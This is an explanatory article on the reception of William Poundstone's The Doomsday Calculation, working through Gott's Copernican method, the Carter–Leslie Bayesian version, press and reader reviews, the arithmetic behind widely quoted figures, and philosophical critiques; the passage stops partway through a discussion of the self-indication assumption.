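# Reception and criticism of William Poundstone's The Doomsday Calculation

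## What does the book argue, and how did Poundstone present it?

*The Doomsday Calculation* is a popular science book by the American writer William Poundstone about the doomsday argument, which holds that our place in the order of human births, or in the lifetime of the species, is evidence about how long humanity will last. Poundstone has written seventeen books, including *Fortune's Formula* and *Are You Smart Enough to Work at Google?*, and has also written for the *Economist*, *Harper's* and the *New York Times*.

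Little, Brown Spark published Poundstone's *The Doomsday Calculation* in the United States on 4 June 2019. Oneworld published the same book in Britain two days later as *How to Predict Everything*. *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, a paper on the method at the centre of the book, mentions that the science writer Timothy Ferris had already used the British title for a story about J. Richard Gott, the Princeton astrophysicist behind the method. Both publishers begin their descriptions with Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising the probability of a hypothesis when new evidence arrives. Oneworld adds that the calculation "predicts that the human species will become extinct in 760 years", a much stronger claim than any Poundstone derives.

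Leon (2020), a catalogue editor at the bookseller NHBS, outlines the book's two halves in a review. Poundstone begins with Bayes' theorem and moves quickly to the doomsday debate, in which he identifies two schools. Gott reasons only from how long something has existed, while the astrophysicist Brandon Carter and the philosopher John Leslie start from prior probabilities of extinction and revise them. Carter had the idea first but was reluctant to discuss it widely, and he encouraged Leslie to promote it, which led to Leslie's *The End of the World* (1996). Poundstone then goes through twelve common refutations and explains why he thinks they fail. He also covers people who modify or dispute the argument, such as William Wells, who thinks a post-apocalyptic future is more likely than total extinction, and the physicist Carlton Caves, one of Gott's critics.

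In the second half, Poundstone applies the reasoning to other questions: whether we live in a simulation, whether a physics experiment could destroy the universe, whether to fear artificial intelligence, how common intelligent life is, and whether there are many worlds or many universes. He connects these questions through self-sampling, which means treating yourself as a random member of some group. In a passage quoted by Kirkus Reviews, he writes that with Bayes' rules and self-sampling together, "we can address cosmic mysteries".

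Some of these connections are close. The Drake equation, a formula for estimating how many civilisations in the galaxy we might detect, includes a term for how long they last, which is the doomsday question applied to other civilisations. Other connections are looser, such as the "Copernican outlook" Poundstone brings to the stock market. He cites Hendrik Bessembinder, who studied every stock on three American exchanges from 1926 to 2015 and found that most did worse than Treasury bills and that the median stock lasted barely seven years. Indexes hide this because they drop companies that stop doing well. This is a good lesson about selection effects in data, but it doesn't depend on any claim about random observers.

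### Gott's Copernican method

In the *New Scientist* article *A grim reckoning*, Gott (1997) recalls standing at the Berlin Wall in the summer of 1969 and wondering how long it would last. He had no special knowledge of East–West relations, but he knew that the Wall was eight years old and that the timing of his holiday was unrelated to when it was built or when it would come down. He therefore treated his visit as a random moment in the Wall's existence.

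Suppose the Wall has stood for *t* years and a fraction *f* of its life is over. Its whole life is then *t*/*f* years, and its future is *t*(1 − *f*)/*f*. A random moment has a 50% chance of falling in the middle half of the lifetime, where *f* lies between 1/4 and 3/4. At *f* = 1/4 the future is three times as long as the past, and at *f* = 3/4 it is a third as long. The Wall was eight years old, so Gott told a friend it had a 50% chance of lasting between 2⅔ and 24 more years. It came down twenty years later, in November 1989.

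When Gott published the method in *Nature* in 1993, he switched to the 95% level that scientists usually require. The middle 95% of a lifetime runs from *f* = 1/40 to *f* = 39/40, so the future lasts between 1/39 and 39 times as long as the past. He called this the Copernican method, after the astronomer who argued that the Earth is not at the centre of the universe. *Homo sapiens* is about 200,000 years old, so the method gives us between 5,100 and 7.8 million more years. That range is not alarming, and Gott himself observed that the implied total lifespan is in line with that of other hominids and mammals. He still concluded that we urgently need to plant a colony on Mars while we have a space programme.

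Gott also tested the formula. *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program* (Gott 2007) reports that 40 of the 44 plays and musicals running in New York on the day of the *Nature* paper had since closed, all within the predicted limits. For the 313 heads of state and government in power that day, the formula had been correct for 295 and wrong for 17, with one case still open. The leaders are the better test because the formula failed about as often as it should. The plays mostly show how wide the interval is, since its upper end is 1,521 times its lower end.

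Gott also sets limits on the method. Wedding guests can't use it to predict how long the marriage will last, because they came to see its beginning. Actuarial tables are a better guide to your own lifespan. He thinks the method is most useful for something like the human race, where we have a single case and no tables.

### Where the 760 years come from

When humanity's lifetime is measured in years, Gott's method gives a median forecast of another 200,000 years, because a random moment is as likely to fall in the first half of a lifetime as in the second. Poundstone gets 760 years by counting births instead.

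Poundstone sets out the steps in *A math equation that predicts the end of humanity* (2019), an essay for the news site Vox. The human population has exploded in the past few millennia, so a random human is much more likely to live in a crowded century than in a sparsely populated one. To allow for this, Poundstone counts lives instead of years. If everyone who has ever lived or ever will were listed in order of birth, half the people would be in the first half of the list. In a passage reprinted in BroBible's *Expert Predicts The Human Race Will Become Extinct*, he points out that this is "necessarily right", however long the list turns out to be. He then assumes that he is a random name on the list, with even odds of being in either half.

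If he is in the second half, fewer people will come after him than came before. Demographers estimate that about 100 billion people have been born. About 130 million people are born each year, and at that rate another 100 billion births would take 769 years, which Poundstone gives as "about 760".

In the book Poundstone calls the 760-year figure his "standard answer" to the question of how long we have, and labels it a "median birth-clock Copernican prediction translated into years". It leaves a 50% chance that humanity lasts longer, perhaps much longer. By Gott's reasoning, the chance that future births will exceed *k* times past births is 1/(1 + *k*), so setting *k* to 1 gives the even odds at 760 years. On Poundstone's inputs, the 50% interval runs from about 260 to 2,300 years, and the 95% interval from about 20 to 30,000 years. If the birth rate stays constant, Gott's formula makes any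 given year around 2780 only a quarter as likely to be humanity's last as a year close to the present.

The figure also changes with its inputs. Scientific American's *Can math predict the end of humanity?* uses 117 billion past births and 132 million a year, which puts the median at about 886 years. Scientific American's *Math predicts humans could go extinct in about 17,000 years* uses nearly the same numbers but calculates the span that humanity has only a 5% chance of outlasting, which is 17,100 years. Both articles apply the same argument as Poundstone and differ from him mainly in which point on the curve they present.

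The argument is also weak when it converts births to years. Poundstone concedes that if the birth rate fell sharply, the next 100 billion births would take much longer, a point he credits to the physicist Holger Bech Nielsen, who came up with a version of the argument independently. Poundstone finds this little comfort, since a collapse in births might mean a catastrophe with a handful of survivors. But births could also fall without a catastrophe. The philosopher Nick Bostrom notes in *The Doomsday Argument*, a chapter that examines both schools, that a much smaller population or much longer individual lives would make the same number of births compatible with millions of years of survival. The method limits only the number of births, and converting that limit to years requires a forecast of birth rates, which the method doesn't supply.

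### The Carter–Leslie version

The publishers' descriptions feature Bayes' theorem prominently, but Poundstone can reach 760 years without it, by cutting a list in half. Carter and Leslie need the theorem because they begin with prior probabilities, which are the probabilities you would give to various human futures before considering your own place in the sequence.

For two competing hypotheses, the posterior odds (the odds after the evidence) equal the prior odds multiplied by the ratio of the likelihoods, according to the theorem. A likelihood is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. Gott illustrates this with two urns, an example he adapted from Leslie. One urn holds balls numbered 1 to 10, and the other holds balls numbered 1 to 1,000. You choose an urn at random and draw ball number 7. The chance of that draw was 1/10 from the small urn and 1/1,000 from the large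 one, so the odds are now 100 to 1 that you have the small urn.

Put people in place of the balls. Suppose that the total number of humans who will ever live is either 200 billion or 200 trillion, and that you begin by thinking the two equally likely. Your birth rank, your number in the order of all human births, is about 100 billion. If you could equally well have had any rank, the chance of this one is 1 in 200 billion on the smaller total and 1 in 200 trillion on the larger. Then:

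posterior odds = (0.5 / 0.5) × (1/200 billion) / (1/200 trillion) = 1,000 to 1

in favour of the smaller total. You started undecided and end up 99.9% sure that humanity is about halfway through its births.

Any birth rank below 200 billion gives the same result, but the priors matter a great deal. In a similar example with a rank of 60 billion, Bostrom starts with only a 5% probability for the smaller total, and the same factor of 1,000 raises it to about 98%. Someone who started at one in a million would end at about one in a thousand. Leslie stresses that the argument shifts whatever probability you had, so a person who was extremely confident of a long future may remain fairly confident. He also hopes that people who accept the shift will work harder to reduce the risks, which would lower both the prior and the posterior.

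The argument depends on the two likelihoods, which rest on the self-sampling assumption, the assumption that you should reason as if you were drawn at random from all the actual observers in some group, called your reference class. Bostrom makes the case for it in *A Primer on the Doomsday Argument* with a hundred people in a hundred cubicles, ninety of them blue on the outside and ten red. Nobody inside can see the colour. If everyone bets that their own cubicle is blue, ninety people win, whereas only about fifty win if everyone decides their bet by tossing a coin, so it seems sensible to treat yourself as a random occupant.

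He then numbers the cubicles and has a fair coin decide whether someone creates people in all hundred or only in the first ten. You find yourself in cubicle 7. By the same reasoning as with the urns, the probability that there are only ten people rises from 50% to about 91%. Finally, Bostrom replaces cubicle numbers with birth ranks. Much of the philosophical debate since then has been about whether that step is legitimate.

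Gott's method and the Bayesian one agree when the Bayesian starts from one particular vague prior. Gott takes up a puzzle from the statistician Harold Jeffreys, in which a traveller arrives in an unfamiliar town, sees a tram numbered 100 and wonders how many trams there are. Jeffreys started from a deliberately vague prior that gives each possible total *n* a weight proportional to 1/*n*. Bayes' theorem then puts the chance that the town has at least *N* trams at 100/*N*, so there is a 50% chance of 200 or more. The Copernican method gives the same answer. Replacing 100 with 100 billion gives Poundstone's median, so his 760 years are what a Bayesian would conclude after starting with no particular information about human prospects. A prior based on evidence about asteroids or nuclear weapons will generally give a different number, so it matters which version of the argument Poundstone endorses.

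### Essays, interviews and talks

Poundstone endorses Gott's version of the doomsday argument. In *The Doomsday Calculation: FAQ*, which he posted on his website in April 2019, he says that he started out, "like almost everyone else", thinking the argument "completely nuts", a classic paradox with a hidden error. As he worked, he came to think that Gott's version contains no "error" (the scare quotes are his). He adds that Gott's predictions are valid statements of probability "given its modest assumptions", but a critic could agree that the predictions are valid given those assumptions and still deny that the assumptions are modest. The preceding answer in the FAQ explains the doomsday argument through Bayesian probability and self-sampling, so a reader could easily miss that he is endorsing the version that leaves out prior probabilities.

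Poundstone is cheerful about the result. In the FAQ's only mention of AI, he suggests that anyone who thinks seriously about nuclear war, bioterrorism, climate change and AI may feel that even odds on another 760 years are "pretty good!" In the book, he is surprised at how often people respond to the number with relief, since they take it to mean that everyone they know will be spared. He is more earnest elsewhere in the book, where he writes that a long human future is possible but we may have to earn it, and that "the first rule of defying the odds is to never deny the odds."

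On 27 June the *Wall Street Journal* ran Poundstone's essay "'Doomsday' Math Says Humanity May Have Just 760 Years Left". Briggs, a statistician who rejects the argument outright, quotes the essay in his post *The Doomsday Argument Is Doomed*. In the quoted line, Poundstone compares probabilities to "an ever-changing river into which we can never step twice". His example is advertisers, who revise their picture of you every time you swipe your phone. This is a fair account of Bayesian updating, but the 760-year figure comes from a method in which the only evidence is a count of past births.

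The Vox essay was circulating by 5 July. In it, Poundstone retells the story of his conversion, with "absurd" in place of "completely nuts", and recalls his first objection, that a prediction has to rest on data, not mathematics. He quotes a hostile physicist, Eric Lerner, who calls the argument "pseudo-science". His own verdict, that the prediction "merits serious attention", is milder than in April. He says the argument gives the date of our end "(very, very approximately)", a loose description of a median, but a few paragraphs later he correctly explains that the chance of surviving past 760 years is also 50%.

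Poundstone also discussed the book on podcasts. Skeptic's *The Doomsday Calculation* (2019), episode 76 of the Science Salon series, is a conversation with the host, Michael Shermer, whose praise for the book appears on Oneworld's sales page. They recorded it on 27 June, the day of the *Wall Street Journal* essay, and Skeptic released it on 23 July. The programme notes list the simulation question, extraterrestrial life, the multiverse, Warren Buffett's record as an investor and the life expectancy of romances, but not AI. Science Focus' *Can we really predict when doomsday will happen?*, for British listeners, is an interview about the Oneworld edition. Its advertised subjects include how long the species has left and whether we can shift the odds. Poundstone also gave a talk at Duke University, billed as Duke Science & Society's *The Doomsday Calculation*, for which the organisers listed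 "out-of-control artificial intelligence" alongside nuclear war and climate change as an unprecedented risk.

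## What did reviewers and the press make of it?

Most reviewers enjoyed the book, though the bloggers among them doubted its arguments. Reviewers generally agreed that Poundstone writes clear, lively prose about interesting people, but they disagreed about whether his material fits together and whether there is enough of it. The news coverage was cruder, with several sites presenting a median as a forecast of extinction. A few of the numbers in circulation were wrong or badly labelled.

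### The reviews

Kirkus Reviews (2019), an American trade magazine, posted its review on 23 March, more than ten weeks before publication. The reviewer called the book "an amusing, entertaining effort to answer the unanswerable" and assigned it to the "Malcolm Gladwell school of writing", in which an author makes an implausible statement and then offers evidence that it's true, "maybe". The reviewer also found "perhaps less than meets the eye", because the results are always probabilities. That is an odd complaint about a book on probability. A better reason for caution is that these probabilities depend on treating yourself as a random human.

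The trade magazine Publishers Weekly was less enthusiastic, calling the book "intriguing, if less than revelatory" (*Books by William Poundstone and Complete Book Reviews*). It had called an earlier Poundstone book, about outguessing other people, "intriguing and immensely useful".

The warmest review came from a newspaper reviewer, and RealClearBooks published its opening paragraphs on 2 September 2019 under the title *How Much Time Do We Have Left?*. The reviewer wonders whether doomsday predictions are only "a geeks' parlor game", and enjoys being persuaded by Poundstone first of one view and then of its opposite. This matches Poundstone's view, given in his FAQ, that a good way to write popular science is to find a topic "on which many smart people disagree".

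Leon, the NHBS catalogue editor, found the book "a fun and energetic romp" that lacks some focus and structure. He thinks it is divided between two subjects, and suggests that readers who want a survey of what Bayes' theorem can do would be better off with *The Theory That Would Not Die*, and those interested in the threats themselves with *End Times*. He praises Poundstone's concise account of the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, but finds the pages on the multiverse too brief. He thinks they mention cosmic inflation so casually that a reader might miss how strange it is.

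The timeteam blog's August 2019 review of the British edition was harsher. The blogger remembered Poundstone's *Prisoner's Dilemma* as more interesting and called the substance of this book "thin", little more than Bayes' theorem combined with the Copernican principle. The blogger also found Wikipedia's explanation of Gott easier to follow, but valued the material on companies, especially the observation that only two of Warren Buffett's ten best holdings were less than a century old.

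The same blogger says that the book never considers what might cause the events it predicts. David Wineberg, who reviewed it in April 2019 for the advance-copy site NetGalley and for Goodreads, by contrast lists nuclear war, disease, food shortages and meteorites among its themes. Both descriptions are partly right, because Poundstone discusses many threats but uses none of them to calculate his figure of 760 years.

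Wineberg's review is enthusiastic but careless. He found the book "fast paced, lightly written and for such a morose topic, totally enjoyable". He calls Poundstone "Gladstone" five times, after naming him correctly in the first sentence. He also concludes that the book contains no optimistic theories and that "all the math" puts the end near, "relatively speaking", but Gott's calculation in years, which Kirkus reports, gives humanity up to 7.8 million more.

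### Complaints about the thought experiments

Several people objected to the book's puzzles. The timeteam blogger thought there were too many. A Goodreads reader who usually finds Poundstone clear and concise complained in October 2019 that he had set them up badly, leaving out necessary information or adding irrelevant details. The reader's examples included Sleeping Beauty, in which experimenters wake a sleeper once or twice depending on a coin toss, erase her memory of any earlier waking, and ask her how likely it is that the coin landed heads. Omitting a condition such as the memory loss changes the problem and can make it impossible to follow. A second reader agreed that the book needs to be supplemented with online searches.

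A deeper objection appears in the Antick Musings blog post *The Doomsday Calculation by William Poundstone* (2023). The blogger calls Poundstone "a born explainer" and finds the book fun, but "rarely" finds its arguments convincing because they depend on unrealistic assumptions. The blogger compares them to the Monty Hall problem, which the book doesn't use. A contestant picks one of three doors, and the host opens another to show it has no prize. Switching to the remaining door wins two times in three, provided that the host always has to open a losing door. If the host can choose whether to open one, as the blogger imagines, the standard answer no longer follows.

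This is a fair way to attack the doomsday argument, which also depends on an assumption about how the evidence was selected. The blogger adds that the arguments fail "if you don't agree with the priors". That objection applies better to the Carter–Leslie version than to the one Poundstone endorses, since Gott's method doesn't require priors.

Readers also disagreed about how hard the book is. One NetGalley member expected a struggle but found it "very easy to read", while a Goodreads reader called it "pretty tough pop science" that would suit people with a mathematical background. Another, who knew some statistics, wanted more technical detail. He recognised Gott's rule as a familiar confidence interval applied to time, and enjoyed the explanation of it in the first third of the book more than the applications that follow. Wineberg and Leon give no sign of finding the mathematics difficult,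 but neither they nor the two bloggers test any of Poundstone's replies to the twelve standard refutations. Their reviews are therefore better evidence of how the book reads than of whether its reasoning is sound.

### Ratings and endorsements

In February 2026, the American edition of Poundstone's book had 357 ratings on Goodreads, with an average of 3.6 out of 5. In June 2026, the British edition had 70 ratings, with an average of 3.2. About 58% of the American edition's ratings were four or five stars, compared with 36% for the British edition.

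The two editions have the same text, so the title is the most likely reason for the gap. One reader of the British edition, *How to Predict Everything*, expected a survey of prediction methods and called the book "a bait-and-switch", though he ended up enjoying it. Another called it "a mistake purchase" and complained that only one chapter dealt with Bayesian prediction. Ratings like these come from a small, self-selected group and mostly measure whether the book matched people's expectations, which the British title had misled.

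The publishers' pages also carry endorsements, which are not independent reviews. The American publisher prints two. Gott calls the book "very interesting and definitive", but he is one of its main subjects and invented the method it defends. He can judge whether Poundstone describes the method correctly, but is badly placed to judge whether its critics get a fair hearing. Michael Shermer, who later interviewed Poundstone on his podcast, writes that one equation and a handful of principles "may very well save humanity". Poundstone does not claim this for the calculation, which by his account gives even odds either way.

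Oneworld also quotes Bobby Duffy, who wrote *The Perils of Perception*, calling the book "a fascinating sweep". It includes praise from *E&T Magazine*, which found the book "thoroughly entertaining", and from Leon's review, credited to his blog, The Inquisitive Biologist. The sales page for the British edition quotes Leon as far as "philosophical and cosmological ideas" and then skips to "an engagingly written foray". The cut removes the rest of the first sentence, where Leon criticizes the book for lacking focus and structure. He also promises an engaging read only to people who are "not turned off" by speculative scenarios.

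### Checking the numbers

Kirkus's reviewer illustrates Bayes' theorem with a woman whose mammogram is positive. One per cent of women have breast cancer, the test is 90% accurate, and the reviewer gives her chance of having the disease as "about 1 in 9". The correct figure is 1 in 12. Out of 1,000 women, ten have cancer and the test detects nine of them. It also gives a false alarm for 99 of the 990 healthy women, so only nine of the 108 positive results are real. Even with the correct figure, the example shows that a fairly accurate test for a rare disease produces mostly false alarms.

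Kirkus Reviews also presents Gott's range of 5,100 to 7.8 million years as an application of Bayes' theorem. The range is correct, but Gott derived it without the theorem. This confusion is common in the coverage, and the publishers encouraged it by advertising Bayes so prominently. It may also explain why an Amazon reader, quoted by the news site Moguldom, complained that Poundstone never really shows where the figure of 760 comes from. The reader had followed the examples of Bayes' theorem and was waiting for one that produced 760, but there isn't one, because the number doesn't depend on the theorem.

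The newspaper reviewer's most alarming statement is that some estimates anticipate our demise "in as little as 12 years". This probably comes from a range that BroBible attributes to Gott in 1993, which gives humanity a 95% chance of ending between 12 and 18,000 years from then. The abstract of Gott's *Nature* paper gives a very different range, a total lifespan of 0.2 to 8 million years for our species. The ranges could both be Gott's if he based the shorter one on the number of births and the longer one on the number of years.

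The arithmetic supports this reading. The upper end of Gott's 95% interval is always 1,521 times the lower end, and 18,000 is 1,500 times 12. The lower end is 1/39 of the past, so all past births in the calculation must have equaled about 468 years (12 × 39) of births at the current rate. Seventy billion past births at 150 million a year would give about that figure.

Poundstone uses a larger number of past births and a slightly lower birth rate, so past births equal 769 years of births at that rate. Dividing by 39 gives 19.7 years, which is almost certainly the source of the statement in Oneworld's blurb that "some argue that we might only have twenty years left". The 20-year and 760-year figures are the lower end of a 95% interval and the median from a single calculation, although the blurb presents them as a "disagreement over how to apply the formula". Gott's method gives a probability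 of only 2.5% that humanity will end before the lower limit.

The timeteam blogger credits Gott with another figure, a 95% chance of extinction within 9,120 years. The remaining 5% all lies beyond that limit, so there can be up to 19 times as many future births as past ones. At 125 million births a year, 60 billion births, the number assumed for the past, would take 480 years, and 19 times 480 is 9,120.

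| Figure | Where it appeared | What was counted | Chance that humanity ends sooner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 years | RealClearBooks, BroBible | Births | 2.5% |
| 20 years | Oneworld's blurb | Births | 2.5% |
| 760 years | Poundstone and most news stories | Births | 50% |
| 5,100 years | Kirkus Reviews | Years | 2.5% |
| 9,120 years | The timeteam blog | Births | 95% |
| About 17,100 years | Scientific American | Births | 95% |
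| 18,000 years | BroBible | Births | 97.5% |
| 7.8 million years | Kirkus Reviews | Years | 97.5% |

According to Leon, some critics rejected the whole argument because such figures vary so widely. Much of the variation comes from quoting different points on the same curve, and some from different birth estimates. Counting years instead of births makes a more serious difference, because it changes the median from 760 years to 200,000.

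### From a median to an expert's prediction

Popular sites repackaged Poundstone's Vox essay. BroBible's headline was "Expert Predicts The Human Race Will Become Extinct In The Next 760 Years". The headline calls Poundstone an expert, but he is a journalist who studied physics at MIT, and the method is Gott's. It also omits that the predicted chance of extinction in that time is 50%. Further down, though, BroBible reprints Poundstone's explanation that we are just as likely to survive beyond 760 years, as does Moguldom.

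Moguldom made a different mistake. It explained Bayes' theorem by borrowing the technology site DZone's description of software that finds patterns in "real data that actually occurred" and uses them to make predictions. That is one use of the theorem in computing, but there is no data on past human extinctions, and the doomsday argument is interesting partly because it tries to make a prediction without such data.

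Mac Slavo wrote *Poundstone: There's A 50% Chance Humans Die-Off Within 760 Years* for the site SHTFplan, and the financial blog ZeroHedge republished it. His headline keeps the 50%. He quotes a caveat that Gott gave the *New York Times* in 1993, that anyone with specific information about the human race "can estimate its life span more realistically". This is one of the most important limits on the method, and the other two stories leave it out. Slavo then says he is surprised the end isn't expected sooner, given how "the elite globalists are manipulating everything". He also quotes the *Nature* abstract, which gives a range of 0.2 to 8 million years, but doesn't mention the odd mismatch with the 760 years in his headline.

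Treating the median as a deadline can also make the calculation sound more comforting than it is. BroBible tells readers that nobody is in "immediate danger" and suggests warning "the next 10 generations or so", though ten generations would cover the median of 760 years only if each lasted 76 years. On Poundstone's inputs, humanity has about a 1 in 11 chance of ending within the next 76 years, which should frighten anyone who accepts the argument. Poundstone describes people feeling relieved when they hear his number, and their relief comes from the same misunderstanding.

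The headlines also affected the book's reception. One Goodreads commenter called it "useless" in May 2020 after reading only a *New Zealand Herald* article about it. His main objection was that a forecast with even odds can never be wrong. No single outcome could refute such a forecast, but a method that produces many of them can be checked against the results, as Gott did with world leaders.

### A religious reply

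The Christian ministry Amazing Facts responded to Poundstone's *Wall Street Journal* essay in *Has a Computer Pinpointed When the World Will End?*. The *Journal*'s subheading probably suggested that title by describing Bayes' theorem as an equation "that powers today's computer algorithms". The essay itself did not involve a computer pinpointing a date.

The ministry's writer calls 760 years, counted from Gott's 1993 paper, the "outer limit" for another 100 billion births. The article suggests that the planet could be in peril after that, from overpopulation or from having too few young people to support the old. This treats the 100 billionth future birth as the trigger for a disaster, whereas Poundstone uses it only to divide the longer possible futures from the shorter ones. The writer also repeats a suggestion, credited to Poundstone, that Bayes was looking for proof of the Bible's miracles.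 Leon is more cautious and observes that nobody knows what Bayes intended, since his manuscript was found only after his death.

The article doesn't dispute Gott's mathematics, and says his successful Broadway predictions make the doomsday argument "a tad more compelling". It argues that scripture is a better guide to the future because its earlier prophecies have come true "often in exacting detail", and it directs readers to a free study lesson and a video for sale. Gott and the ministry both cite past successes as a reason to trust a prediction about the end of the world. But Gott stated the limits of his predictions before the shows closed and the leaders left office, so other people could count his failures.

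## Does the book treat the doomsday argument fairly?

In the book, Poundstone rejects twelve common refutations of the doomsday argument. Leon's review doesn't list the twelve, but the review and Poundstone's essays mention several objections. Some people dismiss the argument because its forecasts vary so much, though many of those forecasts are points on a single curve. Poundstone quotes the physicist Eric Lerner, who called the argument "a mere manipulation of numbers". Others object that Gott leaves out prior probabilities, or that his method only suits things with no typical lifespan.

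Lerner's complaint is weak because the argument does use data, our birth rank. The dispute is about how much we can infer from that one number. The complaints about priors and typical lifespans are harder to answer.

Poundstone has good reason to distrust quick refutations. Bostrom writes in *Invalid Objections Against the Doomsday Argument* that he has met over a hundred objections, many of them inconsistent with one another, so a good number must be wrong. Poundstone quotes his remark that the argument "does not fail for any trivial reason". But a critic needs only one objection that works, and Bostrom thinks the argument does fail.

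No philosopher seems to have published a response to the book, and neither does anyone featured in it except Gott, who endorsed it. The statistician William Briggs replied to Poundstone's *Wall Street Journal* essay. The other critics wrote about the doomsday argument itself, most of them long before the book came out in 2019.

### Briggs's reply

Briggs had written most of his post by December 2015, when readers were already arguing with him in the comments. He added a short update on the day the essay appeared. He hadn't read Poundstone's book, but wrote that he would "hate to think" Poundstone's "entire book revolves around the same error".

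The error Briggs has in mind concerns a bag of balls numbered from 1 to *N*. If you draw ball *j*, he argues, you know only that *N* is at least *j*, because you have been told nothing about how large *N* might be. Any further conclusion must come from an assumption you added yourself. In the same way, he thinks your birth rank proves only that at least that many humans will have lived, and leaves you "blind about the future of humanity".

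To show where the further conclusions come from, he supposes that *N* is somewhere between 20 and 40, with all 21 values equally likely. Each starts with a probability of about 0.048. You draw ball 1, which has a chance of 1/*N* of coming up, so Bayes' theorem gives:

P(*N* | ball 1) = (1/*N*) / (1/20 + 1/21 + … + 1/40) = (1/*N*) / 0.731

The probability that *N* is 20 rises to 0.068, and the probability that it is 40 falls to 0.034. (Briggs prints 0.044 and 0.015, which fit a range of 20 to 60.) Any ball from 1 to 20 gives the same result. Small totals are now more likely, but Briggs calls the exercise "cheating" because he made up the range of 20 to 40 and the draw only tightened it a little.

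Briggs is right that you can't get a probability for *N* without a prior. This is a serious problem for Gott's version, which doesn't state one. It is much less of a problem for Carter and Leslie, who ask how your birth rank should change whatever opinion you already hold. Briggs lists evidence that might inform such an opinion, including demographics, politics and epidemics. In his own example, totals of 20 and 40 start out equally likely and 20 ends up twice as likely as 40, which is the same kind of shift toward a smaller total that the doomsday argument describes.

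### A method that is usually right

The commenter SteveBrooklineMA made the best case for the other side. Whatever *N* is, a ball drawn at random will have a number greater than *N*/20 at least 95% of the time. When it does, *N* is less than 20 times that number. Someone who always says "*N* is less than 20 times my number" will therefore be right at least 95% of the time, without needing a prior.

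Briggs answered with a case in which *N* is known to be 20. The announcement is false if you draw ball 1 and true if you draw any other ball, so its probability is always 0 or 1, never 95%. But ball 1 comes up once in twenty draws, so the announcement is right nineteen times out of twenty, as the commenter said.

The commenter was describing a method's success rate over many draws, while Briggs wanted the posterior probability for the one ball in your hand. A method can have an excellent success rate and still be hopeless in a case you can recognise. The same distinction answers what Scientific American calls the caveman objection, that an early human using this reasoning would have badly underestimated our future. He would have, but the method is bound to fail for the first few people in any list, and we can't use the method to determine whether we are among them.

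The two quantities agree if you start from the 1/*N* prior that Jeffreys used in his tram problem. Multiplying it by the likelihood, which is also 1/*N*, gives a posterior proportional to 1/*N*². For large *j*, the total then has a 95% chance of being less than 20*j*, which matches the commenter's figure.

So Poundstone is right about the success rate when he says that Gott's version contains no "error". But a person who reads that humanity has a 50% chance of ending within 760 years will take that figure as a posterior, which requires the 1/*N* prior or something equivalent. Briggs calls such priors "triply cheating" because their weights add up to infinity. That seems too harsh, since the posterior adds up to one. It matters more whether the prior describes what anyone believes about the human future.

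Other priors that seem equally uninformative give very different answers. In a 2024 blog post, *Reasoning about doom*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz tries a prior that treats every total number of humans from 1 to 10^100 as equally likely. Given our birth rank, any particular small total is still more probable than any particular large one, but there are vastly more large totals. He finds that we are therefore far more likely to be in the first half of all humans than in the second. With a birth rank of 100 billion, the chance that we are past the halfway point is about 0.3%, compared with Poundstone's 50%.

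Nobody should adopt that prior either, since it puts almost all its weight on absurdly large populations. But it shows that the usual example, with only two possible totals, makes the argument look more alarming than it needs to. Schwarz also points out that we know much more than our birth rank. If a colony of bacteria has doubled every hour for days, you expect it to keep growing for a while, and humanity's past growth is similar evidence that we will too. But we also have reasons to think our growth will soon stop, and Schwarz finds it "really hard to assess how it all adds up".

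### Dogs, Broadway shows and typical lifespans

The physicist Carlton Caves, whom Poundstone discusses, tested Gott's confidence in his rule by offering him a bet. In *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, the 2008 version of a critique he first published in 2000, Caves describes collecting the ages of 24 dogs belonging to people in his department. Gott's rule gives each dog an even chance of living to twice its present age. Caves picked the six dogs that were over ten years old and offered to bet Gott $1,000 on each that it would die before reaching twice its present age, at odds of 2 to 1 in Gott's favour. By his own rule, Gott stood to gain $3,000 on average. Gott declined, saying "I don't do bets", and by June 2008 all six dogs had died.

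Gott defended his rule by saying it applied only to a dog chosen at random from the whole list. Caves agrees, but thinks this restriction undermines Gott's famous predictions, which are all about particular things whose ages he knew. In any large group of dogs, about half are in the first half of their lives, but it doesn't follow that a particular dog, known to be twelve, has an even chance of reaching 24.

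Once you know that something has lasted for a time *t*, Caves argues, you should rule out every lifespan shorter than *t* and otherwise keep the opinions you had. If *Q*(*t*) is the prior probability of lasting at least *t*, then:

P(future is at least *Y* × *t*) = *Q*((1 + *Y*)*t*) / *Q*(*t*)

This equals Gott's 1/(1 + *Y*) at every age only if *Q*(*t*) is proportional to 1/*t*, which means a prior on total lifespans proportional to 1/*T*². Gott had endorsed a prior of 1/*T*. The two priors differ because long-lasting things are more likely to be in progress when you come across them. Caves accounts for this with a factor of *T*, which cancels the 1/*T* likelihood that Gott's calculation relies on.

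The 1/*T*² prior suits something with no characteristic duration. Caves says Gott's rule is "your best bet" if you can't identify any time scale. But most things have a time scale. In *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, the original paper from 2000, he imagines meeting a woman at her fiftieth birthday party. Gott's rule gives her an even chance of passing 100 and a one in three chance of passing 150. Institutions have time scales too, because their loyal supporters and managers change every generation or so.

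The cosmologist Ken Olum (2000), in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*, looked for a time scale in the running times of Broadway shows that opened between June 1970 and May 1990. Gott had tested his rule on Broadway shows. Under a 1/*T* prior, as many shows should last 1 to 10 days as 10 to 100 days. Instead, the numbers peaked at around 50 to 100 days and then fell at a rate close to 1/*T*², which helps explain why Gott did well with established shows. His rule would have failed with new ones, because it gives a show that has been open for four days a 97.5% chance of closing within 156 days, and the true figure was 78%.

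It is less clear that humanity has a characteristic duration, so this is the case where Gott's rule is most likely to work. But Gott himself compares humanity's expected lifespan with that of other mammal species, which is the kind of time scale Caves means. Olum also doubts that the number of people who lived and died before we could destroy ourselves has much bearing on how long we will last. He thinks a sensible forecast has two peaks, one for an early disaster and one for a very long future in which we spread across the galaxy. Poundstone's curve has a single peak at the present and declines smoothly from there.

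### Does existing count as evidence?

Olum argues against the Carter–Leslie version of the doomsday argument using the self-indication assumption, which says that your existence favours hypotheses on which more observers exist. The idea is that if long-lasting things are more likely to be around when you look, large populations may be more likely to include you.

Take the totals of 200 billion and 200 trillion humans again, starting at even odds. The larger population has 1,000 times as many people in it, so on this assumption the fact that you exist makes it 1,000 times more likely. Your birth rank then favours the smaller total by a factor of 1,000, and the odds in favour of the smaller total are:

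1 × (200 billion / 200 trillion) × (1/200 billion) / (1/200 trillion) = 1

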